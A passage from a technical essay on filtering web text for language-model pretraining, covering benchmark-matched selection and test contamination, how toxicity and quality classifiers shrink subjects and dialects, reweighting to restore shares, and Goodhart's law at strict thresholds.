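In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) explicitly selected data to match benchmarks. They scored web documents by similarity to the training questions of ten standard benchmarks, trained a fastText classifier to predict the scores and kept the top 10% of tokens. After training more than 500 models, they estimated that training on DCLM-Baseline takes 2.1 times as much compute to reach the same average accuracy. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for a billion-parameter model in a company preprint, *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*. Replacing the reference set of Li and colleagues with this benchmark-based scoring raised the average over nine benchmarks by 2.4 points.

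Choosing training data to match one test can lower accuracy on others. When Grangier and colleagues sampled web text to match questions from ARC, which contains ARC-Easy and a harder set, ARC-Easy accuracy rose from 58.4% to 71.3%, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 30.1% to 28.9%. Matching a benchmark on correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics and programming problems lowered ARC-Easy accuracy to 42.4%.

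A filter can also raise benchmark scores by selecting the test questions themselves. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of French and English models, hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 web documents and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. The classifier from DCLM-Baseline placed all the hidden questions from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If those questions have leaked onto the web, keeping only the top 5% makes them 20 times as common in the training text, which is 1/Z, the most by which any filter can raise a document's share.

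The same team searched for MMLU questions in the training data of two generations of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open models. They found 24% of the questions in OLMo 2's data, which the DCLM classifier had helped filter, and 1% in its predecessor's. These figures are rough, because exact matching misses reworded copies and counts stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" Every model they tested, including models by other developers, answered the matched questions more accurately overall, but those questions may have been easier.

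Gaperon's own classifier was trained on grades for accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, and it did not rank the hidden questions near the top. The developers report that models trained on the text it selected did poorly on standard benchmarks. Other training choices may have contributed, though the developers doubt that these mattered much. The result suggests that a filter for well-written text and a filter for high test scores select different pages.

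Still, selecting text that resembles some benchmarks can improve a model's scores on others. Mizrahi and colleagues also selected text by similarity to 39 other benchmarks, none of which appeared in the final evaluation, and the resulting models matched or beat those trained on DCLM-Baseline. Sampling text to match MMLU improved scores on all four tests that Grangier and colleagues used. But both evaluations consisted mostly of short questions with known answers, so they give little evidence about abilities such as holding a conversation or telling a story, for which the most useful pages may look nothing like an exam.

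## Which subjects and writers does a threshold remove?

A document's score depends partly on its subject and style, so a threshold keeps a larger fraction of documents on some subjects than on others. This changes the subjects' shares of the training text, even if the developer didn't intend it. The shares of different groups of writers change too, because people differ in dialect, subject matter and page layout.

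### How a subject's share changes

Let m be a subject's share of the corpus and z its pass rate, the fraction of its documents that reach the threshold. A corpus of N documents contains N · m documents on the subject, and N · m · z of them pass. Of all N documents, N · Z pass. The subject's share of the filtered corpus is therefore

new share = (N · m · z) / (N · Z) = m · z / Z

The overall pass rate Z is the average of the subjects' pass rates, weighted by their shares. Suppose sexual health makes up 1% of a corpus and 30% of its pages pass, perhaps because they name body parts, while 85% of everything else passes. Then

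Z = 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.85 = 0.8445

new share = 0.01 × 0.30 / 0.8445 ≈ 0.36%

In a corpus of a million documents, the pages on sexual health drop from 10,000 to 3,000. A developer would hardly notice this from the totals, because Z is about 84.5% and would have been 85% if sexual health had passed as often as everything else. The KL divergence from the original corpus is 0.169 nats for the whole filter, and the change in subject shares accounts for only 0.003 of that, so a filter can remove most of a small subject while barely changing the divergence.

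The same gap in average scores between two subjects changes their proportions more at a stricter threshold. Suppose the scores of both subjects are normally distributed with the same spread, and one subject's average is half a standard deviation below the other's. A threshold that passes 85% of the higher-scoring subject passes 70% of the lower-scoring one, so the ratio of the lower-scoring subject to the higher-scoring one falls by 17%. A threshold that passes only 10% of the higher-scoring subject passes 3.7% of the lower-scoring one, and the ratio falls by 63%.

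### Toxicity filters and marginalised groups

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind scored the C4 corpus with Perspective API and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the whole corpus and on three filtered versions. The filters removed documents with a toxicity score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which correspond to thresholds t of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95.

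| Toxicity limit | Documents kept | Loss on documents with toxicity below 0.1 | Loss on documents with toxicity of 0.5 or more | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |

Only 0.6% of C4's documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. The strictest filter therefore removed more than a hundred documents that scored below 0.5 for each one that scored at or above it. Loss rose most on the toxic documents, as the filter's designers would want, but a model that is worse at predicting toxic text may also be worse at recognising it.

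The team then measured loss on harmless text about particular groups. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the model trained on all of C4 had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412). After filtering, the loss was higher for women than for men. On sentences about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds, the unfiltered model had its lowest loss for Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss most for that group.

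Filtering also increased the model's loss more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in "White-aligned English". The unfiltered model's loss was already higher on African-American English, 5.53 against 4.77. This dialect accounts for 0.07% of C4's documents, so the model had few examples of it even before filtering.

One cause may be that Perspective gave 27.9% of the African-American English tweets a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones. A filter that discarded tweets above 0.5 would keep 72.1% of the first group and 84.6% of the second, which would lower the ratio of African-American English to White-aligned tweets by 15%.

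Human raters found a smaller difference between the dialects in the unfiltered model's text than Perspective's scores showed. When the researchers used the tweets as prompts, Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5 for toxicity for 72% of the African-American English prompts and 59% of the White-aligned ones. Raters who read 100 samples for each dialect gave them average toxicities of 0.11 and 0.10, respectively. The samples are small, but they suggest that much of the gap in Perspective's scores came from the classifier rather than the text.

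Its mistakes were also concentrated on certain words. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of such outputs from the model trained with the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 outputs and judged 34% of them toxic and 32% harmless, with the rest unclear.

Loss can understate such effects. If a filter removed 70% of the sexual-health pages at random, a model that fitted the filtered corpus perfectly would have only about 1.03 nats more loss on each such page, or 0.001 nats per token on a thousand-token page. Welbl and colleagues prove a related bound for filters that screen a model's output. If the filter accepts flagged text with a small probability ε, it raises the loss on an n-token document by at most −ln(ε) / n per token. For a thousand-token document and an ε of one in a hundred million, the limit is 0.018 nats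 per token, even if the classifier flags every mention of a woman. A small gap in loss therefore doesn't rule out unequal treatment, though a large one is evidence of it.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger gaps when they detoxified a finished model, the medium-sized GPT-2. The method closest to threshold filtering continued the model's training on online comments that fewer than 10% of raters had marked as toxic. The other methods steered or screened the model's output.

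Researchers measured the perplexity of detoxified language models, which is e raised to the average loss per token. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. With GeDi, which uses a second language model to steer the first, the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on White-aligned English rose from about 3 to almost 400 as the researchers increased the steering strength. Crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' continuations of African-American English prompts worse in fluency, style and relevance than their continuations of White-aligned prompts.

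Xu and colleagues attribute this to two flaws in the labelled comments. Raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the names of those groups with abuse. A threshold filter that uses a classifier trained on such comments will inherit both flaws. But the size of the effect may differ between steering a finished model and filtering its training text, and part of the increase in perplexity came from training on comments and testing on tweets. The experiments by Welbl and colleagues give more direct evidence about filtering.

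Word lists like the one used to filter C4 can cause similar losses without a classifier. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) audits C4 and provides a version of the corpus without this filter. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) summarises the audit as finding that the word list disproportionately excluded text by and about minority groups.

A finished corpus can't show how much its filter contributed to an imbalance. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese. Much of that gap must come from the web itself. To measure the filter's effect, researchers need pass rates or a comparison of the corpus before and after filtering.

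### Whose pages pass a quality filter?

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl text, then applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. These articles share a genre but vary in subject and in their writers' surroundings.

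In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

The writers' surroundings mattered less. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas had higher average scores, but doubling local home values added only about 1 point, as did a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. All social and school characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools. These gaps can add up for schools in areas that are poor, rural and less educated, and they could still decide whether an article near a threshold passes. GPT-3's developers sampled documents according to their scores instead of applying a hard cut, so the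 change in each group's share of the data can't be worked out from the scores alone.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined adults' websites on a much larger scale. They found 10.3 million sites with a page describing the owner and extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from that page. They then scored another page from each site with ten quality and language filters and simulated two cuts, one keeping only the top 10% of pages and the other removing only the bottom 10%. The table shows, for four classifiers with different reference sets, the subject that gained most under the strict cut and the one that lost most under the mild cut. The formula m · z / Z gives the changes in share.

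| Reference set | Pass rate, top 10% kept | Change in share | Removal rate, bottom 10% removed | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | news and media, 32% | × 3.2 | real estate, 20% | × 0.89 |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | news and media, 28% | × 2.8 | blogs, 21% | × 0.88 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | news and media, 27% | × 2.7 | homes, 21% | × 0.88 |
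| Wikipedia | research and universities, 26% | × 2.6 | cleaning services, 22% | × 0.87 |

Removing the bottom tenth shrinks even the worst-affected subject by about an eighth, while keeping only the top tenth roughly triples the most favoured subject's share. The favoured subjects resemble the reference sets, and occupations follow the same pattern. The classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 43% of game developers' pages under the strict cut and removed 31% of home inspectors' pages under the mild one. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on average, though the relationship was weak.

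Nearly all the filters Lucy and colleagues studied favoured individuals over organisations. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. A set of rules on length, repetition and symbols removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The same rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 19% from legal sites. Many of the fashion pages listed products that the original page probably showed in pictures.

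Language detectors removed pages at different rates depending on region. One widely used detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although every site in the collection had already passed a looser test for English. Some pages contained a second language as well as English, and the detectors also misclassified names of products, people and places as foreign text. The gap for Asia remained after the researchers controlled for subject and page length.

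### How much of a filter's benefit comes from its choice of subjects?

A filter can also be useful because it changes the mix of subjects. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 subjects and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and comment sections. They selected 29 billion tokens with each of two quality classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM-Baseline's. Both classifiers increased the shares of politics, health, history, and science and technology. The FineWeb-Edu classifier changed the mix of subjects more than the DCLM classifier did, but changed the mix of formats less.

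To isolate this effect, they built corpora with the same mix of subjects and formats as each filtered corpus but chose the documents within each subject and format combination at random. They then trained billion-parameter models and averaged each model's accuracy over nine benchmarks.

| Training text | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 51.6% | 51.6% |
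| Same mixture, random documents | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| Documents chosen by the classifier | 54.2% | 55.1% |

The mixture of kinds of page alone gave 84% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's improvement and 35% of the DCLM classifier's. So most of FineWeb-Edu's gain on these tests came from choosing certain kinds of page rather than from choosing better pages within each kind.

The best mixture depended on the benchmark. Science, history and health text helped most on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Text on hobbies, fashion and beauty helped on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of an everyday scene. A model trained on the FineWeb-Edu selection scored 56.0% on HellaSwag, against 57.5% for one trained on unfiltered text. A subject that a quality filter removes as poor text may be useful for a task the developer didn't test.

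What a classifier learns from one language can also affect which pages pass in another. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* describes a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic that ranked French pages almost as a French classifier did (rank correlation 0.88, where 1 means identical order). Billion-parameter models trained on French text chosen by the Nordic classifier had higher average accuracy than those trained on text chosen by the French one. A classifier trained on Romance languages other than French matched the French ranking less well, at 0.71, but its reference set also included more sources, so language isn't the only possible reason.

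This transfer helps developers filter documents in languages with too little trusted text to train a classifier. The study doesn't establish whether the classifiers recognised good writing or only formatting that their reference sets share across languages, such as Wikipedia's layout and the style of instructions and answers. It also measured benchmark accuracy, not how much text on each subject the filter kept. If the classifiers' subject preferences also transfer, a standard learned from other languages could remove documents about local subjects from a language with little text.

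### Intended and accidental losses

A filter removes some of a subject's pages because they are the kind it is meant to remove. A pornography filter should remove a larger share of pages about sex than of pages about gardening, because more of the pages about sex are pornographic. The other removals are classifier mistakes, which can be more common on some subjects than on others.

If someone has judged the documents, the pass rate can be used to separate a filter's mistakes from its correct removals. If a share b of a subject's pages is unacceptable, a perfect filter passes 1 − b of them. Suppose 10% of the sexual-health pages in the example are pornographic and 4% of everything else is unacceptable. A perfect filter would pass 90% of the sexual-health pages and 96% of the rest, and the share of sexual health would fall from 1% to 0.94%. The real filter lowered it to 0.36%, so its mistakes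 account for nearly all the loss. It must have discarded at least two thirds of the acceptable pages on sexual health.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of the hundreds of millions of captioned images it had collected to train DALL·E 2, an image generator. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, the word "woman" then became 14% less frequent in the data and "man" 6%. Women may appear more often in sexualised images, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of them. The classifiers may also have wrongly treated harmless pictures of women as sexual. The two percentages alone aren't enough to tell how much each cause contributed.

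The intended effect of a quality filter is harder to define, because few developers say which subjects they want. FineWeb-Edu's developers selected for educational value, so a loss of celebrity news is arguably intended. GPT-3's classifier had a vaguer aim. Gururangan and colleagues found that it scored articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets similarly. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended far more on which question the student had answered. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored much higher than essays on travelling in groups, a difference that a developer who wanted good writing would have no reason to want.

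### A separate threshold for each subject

A developer can prevent changes in subject shares by ranking documents within each subject and keeping the same fraction Z of every one. Each subject's pass rate z then equals Z, so

new share = m · Z / Z = m

In the example, the developer would lower the threshold for sexual health until 84.45% of its pages passed, and raise the threshold for everything else very slightly. Sexual health would then stay at 1% of the pages. A single threshold for every subject would not do this, because the subjects' scores differ.

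Equal pass rates also fail to account for real differences in how much of each subject is unacceptable. Suppose a developer keeps 85% of each subject with a perfect classifier. If 30% of the pages about celebrity gossip are unacceptable, half of those remain and make up 17.6% of the kept pages on that subject. If no gardening pages are unacceptable, the filter still discards 15% of them. Equal pass rates work best when most differences in scores between subjects come from the classifier rather than the text.

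The answer also depends on how the developer defines a subject. A filter that keeps 85% of pages on sexual health could keep every clinic leaflet and discard most questions from teenagers. Finer categories would help detect such losses, but they contain fewer documents and make sorting errors more likely. Wettig and colleagues placed mathematics under science and technology, so their subject categories can't be used to detect a loss of mathematics within that group. A dialect can appear in any subject, so it would need its own detector.

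Wettig and colleagues tested separate thresholds for different subjects, but they tuned each subject's share of the data to improve MMLU and HellaSwag instead of keeping its original share. This raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 56.2% for the FineWeb-Edu classifier and from 55.1% to 56.1% for the DCLM classifier. The experiment supports choosing subject shares separately from document scores, but it doesn't test whether keeping the web's own shares gives a better model.

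### Restoring lost shares with weights

A developer who has already filtered a corpus can give more weight to documents from the subjects that shrank. The weight that restores a subject's old share is the old share divided by the new one:

weight = m / (m · z / Z) = Z / z

The weight is 0.8445 / 0.30, or about 2.8, for sexual health and 0.8445 / 0.85, or about 0.994, for everything else. Training would then use each remaining sexual-health page about 2.8 times as often as before, and the subject would again make up 1% of the training text.

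OpenAI used this kind of correction for DALL·E 2. *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* describes choosing the weights so that the filtered data matches the distribution before filtering. The Decoder reports that the frequencies of "woman" and "man" ended within about 1% of their original values, instead of 14% and 6% below them.

Weights can restore a subject's share of the corpus but not its removed documents. The sexual-health text in the example would still consist of 3,000 pages, with whatever viewpoints and vocabulary the filter left. If no page on a subject passed, z would be zero and no weight could restore the subject. The weights also amplify the errors the filter misses. Filtering alone can multiply the share of any kind of document by at most 1/Z, which is 1.18 in the example. With the weights, a false medical claim on a sexual-health page that passed could become 1/0.30, or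 3.3, times as common as in the original corpus.

Weighting by subject may not restore the shares that a filter has reduced. In *ToReMi*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) set the weights from the model's loss on each subject during training. For the first 4,000 steps they gave more weight to subjects with above-average loss. Afterwards they lowered the weights of such subjects, assuming that text which was still hard to predict was probably noisy. A subject that a filter had thinned out might have a high loss for lack of examples, so it would gain weight at first and then lose it.

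In a test on a model with 124 million parameters and text in 39 subjects, the method reduced perplexity on most collections of held-out text. Ordinary training did better on some language tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another. The test did not include text where a filter had removed some subjects more than others.

A developer can also loosen the filter. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that, for the next version of the image generator, less selective filters enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women. Unlike weighting, which repeats images that passed, a looser filter restores images that the stricter one removed, but it also admits more of the sexual material that the filter targeted. OpenAI added safeguards outside the training data, including refusals by ChatGPT.

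## Can a stricter threshold select worse documents?

Raising a threshold raises the average score of the documents that pass it. Whether it also raises their quality depends on how score and quality are related among the highest-scoring documents, which are the ones a strict filter keeps. By Goodhart's law, that relationship may weaken there. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it to control something, and filtering relies on the regularity that documents with higher scores usually make better training text.

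### Four kinds of failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen. Their basic model is itself a threshold filter, in which someone who can observe only a proxy for their goal keeps every case where the proxy is at least some value c.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. A document with a very high score probably has both high quality and an error that raised its score, so its quality is usually lower than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate may not be the best.

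Extremal Goodhart occurs when cases with extreme proxy values differ in kind from the ordinary cases where people first noticed the relation between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. In such winds, the relation between the reading and the damage differs from the one engineers measured in milder weather.

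A filter only selects among existing documents, which is enough to produce regressional and extremal Goodhart failures. The causal and adversarial kinds arise only if somebody writes or rewrites documents. Causal Goodhart requires someone to change the proxy or its causes, as when a teacher alters test grades, and adversarial Goodhart requires other people to respond to the proxy in pursuit of their own goals.

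### Noise alone leaves quality rising

Suppose a document's score is its quality plus an error, where quality means how much the document helps the model do what the developer wants. Quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error is independent of quality and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 3. The score then has a variance of 4, and its correlation with quality is 0.5.

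When two variables are jointly normal, the expected value of one is the correlation times the value of the other, with both measured in standard deviations. The mean quality of the kept documents is therefore half their mean standardised score, which is

mean score of kept documents = φ(z) / Z

Here z is the threshold in standard deviations above the average score, φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z, and Z is the pass rate. To keep the top 10%, the developer sets z at 1.28, where the curve's height is 0.1755. The documents kept have a mean score of 1.75 and a mean quality of 0.88. Keeping only the top 1% raises these means to 2.67 and 1.33.

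The score still exaggerates the improvement. In the score's original units, the top 1% of documents average 5.33 above the corpus mean, of which 1.33 is quality and 4.00 is error. The stricter cut does select better documents, though. About one in six of the top 10% is worse than the corpus average, compared with about one in fifteen of the top 1%.

*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. In this model, the correction halves every standardised score, which gives the developer a realistic estimate of quality. But it doesn't change the ranking, so the filter keeps the same documents.

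Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a general version of this result. If quality is normal and the independent error is either normal or confined to a narrow range, expected quality rises linearly or almost linearly with the score. Such error can make a strict filter less effective than hoped, but it can't make the selected documents worse on average than those selected by a milder one.

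### What can make quality fall

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two independent normal variables, which have light tails, is very large, both are usually fairly large, because an extreme value in either one alone is so improbable. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is very large, one is usually extreme and the other ordinary. If errors have a heavier tail than quality, an extreme score therefore nearly always comes from an extreme error.

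Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean quality of cases selected above a threshold t returns to the mean of all cases as t grows. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the mean quality of the selected cases grows without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post by Thomas and Kwa, works through a heavy-tailed example in which mean quality first rises and then falls back towards its starting value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly reports that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the proxy.

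The table compares three invented relations between score and quality. Each entry is the mean quality of the kept documents, in standard deviations above the corpus average.

| Share kept | Normal error | One document in 200 badly mis-scored | Curved relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 3% | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

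The normal-error column shows results for the model above. The next column adds a crude version of a heavy tail, in which one document in 200, chosen without regard to quality, gets an enormous score, perhaps because it repeats some phrase that the classifier learned to associate with its reference set. At a pass rate of 10%, these documents make up about 5% of what the filter keeps. At 1% they make up half, and at 0.1% they make up all of it.

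The last column is a case of extremal Goodhart. The expected quality of a document with standardised score s is 0.6 · s − 0.2 · (s² − 1), so quality rises with the score over most of the range and then falls. For example, an educational score might increase with the number of technical terms, so that the very highest scores go to glossaries and product catalogues. The score in the last column has a correlation of 0.6 with quality across the whole corpus, higher than the 0.5 of the normal model, yet it selects worse documents at every pass rate of 10% or less. A scorer's overall correlation with human judgement is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the documents it selects at a strict threshold. The top 0.1% are also worse than the average document, which independent error can never cause. Thomas and Kwa make this point in the discussion below their post, where they also write that they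 consider extremal Goodhart more important overall, though they did not set out to model it.

If the size of the scoring error depends on document quality, a stricter threshold can lower mean quality even when the errors have light tails. In an example from the same discussion, documents within one standard deviation of average quality are scored with an error of standard deviation 2, and the rest are scored without error. Keeping the top 37% gives a mean quality of 0.74, but keeping the top 5% gives 0.34, because mediocre documents with large positive errors displace good ones. If every document were scored with the same error of standard deviation 2, mean quality would rise from 0.45 to 0.92 between those two cuts, so scoring the best documents more accurately makes the stricter cut worse in this example.

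Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that two reward models gave to 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, an open chat model. The scores of the written texts were close to normal, and one set of scores for random tokens was ambiguous. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but they also say that errors in practice don't seem to be independent of quality. Classifiers for web pages could behave differently from reward models. To find out, somebody would have to judge the quality of the highest-scoring pages by hand. The shape of the score distribution isn't enough, because a threshold uses only the ranking, and a developer can stretch or squeeze the scores into any shape without changing which documents pass.

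All these models add up the quality of individual documents and ignore variety. A corpus can get worse even when each new document is better than the one it replaced, because a language model learns less from the ten-thousandth clear article about smartphones than from the first novel it sees. Xu and colleagues' survey of data strategies accordingly defines the quality of an example by how much it helps a particular model at a particular point in its training. Under that definition, no fixed score can measure quality exactly.

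### Thirteen tests at six levels of strictness

The best-known experiment on this question is small and fairly old. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, copied OpenAI's filtering method for GPT-3. He trained a fastText classifier to distinguish random Common Crawl pages from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to.

For each document, the filter drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter α and kept the document if the number was larger than one minus the score, rather than using a fixed threshold. In the usual form of this procedure, a document with score s passes with probability (2 − s)^(−α). At α = 8, a document that scores 1 always passes, one that scores 0.5 passes about 4% of the time, and one that scores 0 passes about 0.4% of the time. A larger α makes the filter stricter, but some low-scoring text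 gets through at every setting.

Gao built six training sets using filter settings that discarded 41%, 64%, 76%, 83%, 88% and 93% of the documents. He drew on more raw web text for the stricter settings so that each set contained 40 gigabytes, so a shortage of text can't explain the results. He trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set and tested the models on 13 tasks without giving them examples or further training.

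Average accuracy rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Several tasks showed no clear trend because the models scored near chance or the results varied too much, but most of the others followed the same pattern. On almost every task, some milder filter produced a better model than the strictest one. The best setting varied between tasks, and accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts, dropped suddenly. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 had discarded about 98.7% of the text, more than any setting in this experiment.

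Gao's error bars account for the number of test questions but not for the variation between training runs, which can be considerable. His mildest filter already discarded 41% of the documents, so the rise is from one filter to another, not from unfiltered text.

Gao suspected that the classifier was removing good text that did not resemble its reference set. To test this, he trained another classifier to distinguish books from web pages of the OpenWebText kind and used it to measure the share of book-like text in each filtered corpus. If the quality classifier generally gave good writing higher scores, that share should have grown as the filter became stricter, since poor web pages look nothing like books. Instead it stayed about the same until the filter discarded around 60% of documents, and then it dropped sharply. Text resembling PubMed abstracts declined in the same way, but earlier.

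Model accuracy fell too, but at stricter thresholds. On LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, it began to fall when the filter was discarding about 20 percentage points more of the documents than when book-like text began to decline. The gap was smaller for PubMedQA. Gao attributes these gaps to the tests differing somewhat from the collections he used to measure each kind of text.

### Was noise to blame?

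Gao attributed the decline to regressional Goodhart. Under the normal model this can't be right, because independent noise slows the rise in quality but never reverses it. Heavy-tailed noise could reverse it, but Gao's measurements fit better with errors that depend on the type of document. If the errors were independent of everything else, the filter would remove good novels and medical abstracts no faster than good text in general.

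Gao found an error that whole kinds of text had in common. A classifier trained to pick out pages like those in OpenWebText2 gives good novels low scores because novels are rare in OpenWebText2. More training examples would not help, since an ideal estimate of the likelihood ratio would be just as low. Gao also points to this mismatch between the reference set and good text, which is a different failure from noise. A developer can reduce noise with a better classifier, but has to change the reference set, or filter each kind of text separately, to keep the novels.

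In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a reward model that only approximates true quality selects a language model's answers. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it from up to 90,000 comparisons. They then generated up to 60,000 answers to each prompt and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest.

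True quality rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, they found that the gain in quality followed

gain = d · (a − b · d)

where a and b depend on the imitation's size and training data. The gain is largest at d = a / (2b), disappears at twice that distance and becomes a loss beyond it. Larger imitations had a smaller b, so quality peaked later. Gao and colleagues interpret the shortfall in a as regressional Goodhart and b mostly as extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches answers unlike those the imitation was trained on. Their example is an imitation that has learned that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a certain length.

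The experiment is only an analogy for filtering a corpus, because selecting one answer out of 60,000 is far more extreme than most corpus filters, and another model judged the quality. But it confirms, with much cleaner measurements than the 2021 study, that quality can peak and then fall as selection by an imperfect score gets stricter, and that where it peaks depends on how good the scorer is.

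### Why later filters kept helping

Later experiments seem to contradict Gao's result. Nait Saada and colleagues found that accuracy on school science questions mostly kept rising as their filters became stricter, and Li and colleagues chose to keep only the top 10% of documents for DCLM-Baseline. Gao's stricter settings discarded about as much, so strictness alone doesn't explain the difference.

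The difference probably comes from how well the scorer matched the tests. Gao's classifier was built to find pages popular on Reddit, but his tests included novels and medical abstracts, which such pages rarely resemble. Li and colleagues chose their reference set by comparing test results, so their score tracks a document's usefulness for those tests more consistently, at least over the range of thresholds they tried.

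Both patterns appear in the experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues. As the threshold became stricter, the models' loss on the reference set mostly fell and then rose again, as Gao's curve would suggest, while their accuracy improved. So a stricter threshold can select better documents for one purpose and worse ones for another, and the average over 13 varied tasks will peak at a looser threshold than accuracy on the tasks that most resemble the reference set.

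Results also depend on which property is scored. Xu and colleagues cite experiments with QuRating, a method in which a language model compares texts on several properties. Selecting text for its writing style gave the lowest perplexity but hardly better test results than choosing text evenly. Running Gao's 13 tasks on models trained with the newer reference sets, at the same six levels of strictness, would directly test the explanation proposed here.

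### How much of a score is presentation?

One part of the error term in these models can be measured. In the experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, rewriting pages in Wikipedia style moved about 6% of them past the usual FineWeb-Edu threshold. That is large compared with the filter's pass rate of about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If every page had this style, perhaps two in five of the pages that passed would do so because of their presentation. This estimate is rough because the 6% counts pages and the 9% counts tokens.

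The researchers sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subjects, sampled 20,000 from each, and found that the rewritten pages scored higher on average than the originals in every subject. Among pages on books and literature, about three quarters of the rewritten versions scored close to or above the median of the originals.

Of the three classifiers the researchers compared, FineWeb-Edu's had the smallest rise in mean score, but they judged it the worst at keeping rewritten pages out of the highest scores. About 1% of those pages still passed at a threshold of 4. This fits the general pattern that errors that look small across a corpus matter more among the highest-scoring pages. The researchers describe their figures as approximations because the automatic rewriting may have altered the content of some pages.

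Many developers now use language models to rewrite web text before training on it. If they score the text after rewriting it, the score partly measures their own formatting. This is causal Goodhart, because they have changed one of the causes of the score without necessarily changing the quality. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that earlier projects rewrote only pages that had already passed a filter, which avoids the problem.

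### How far the damage can go

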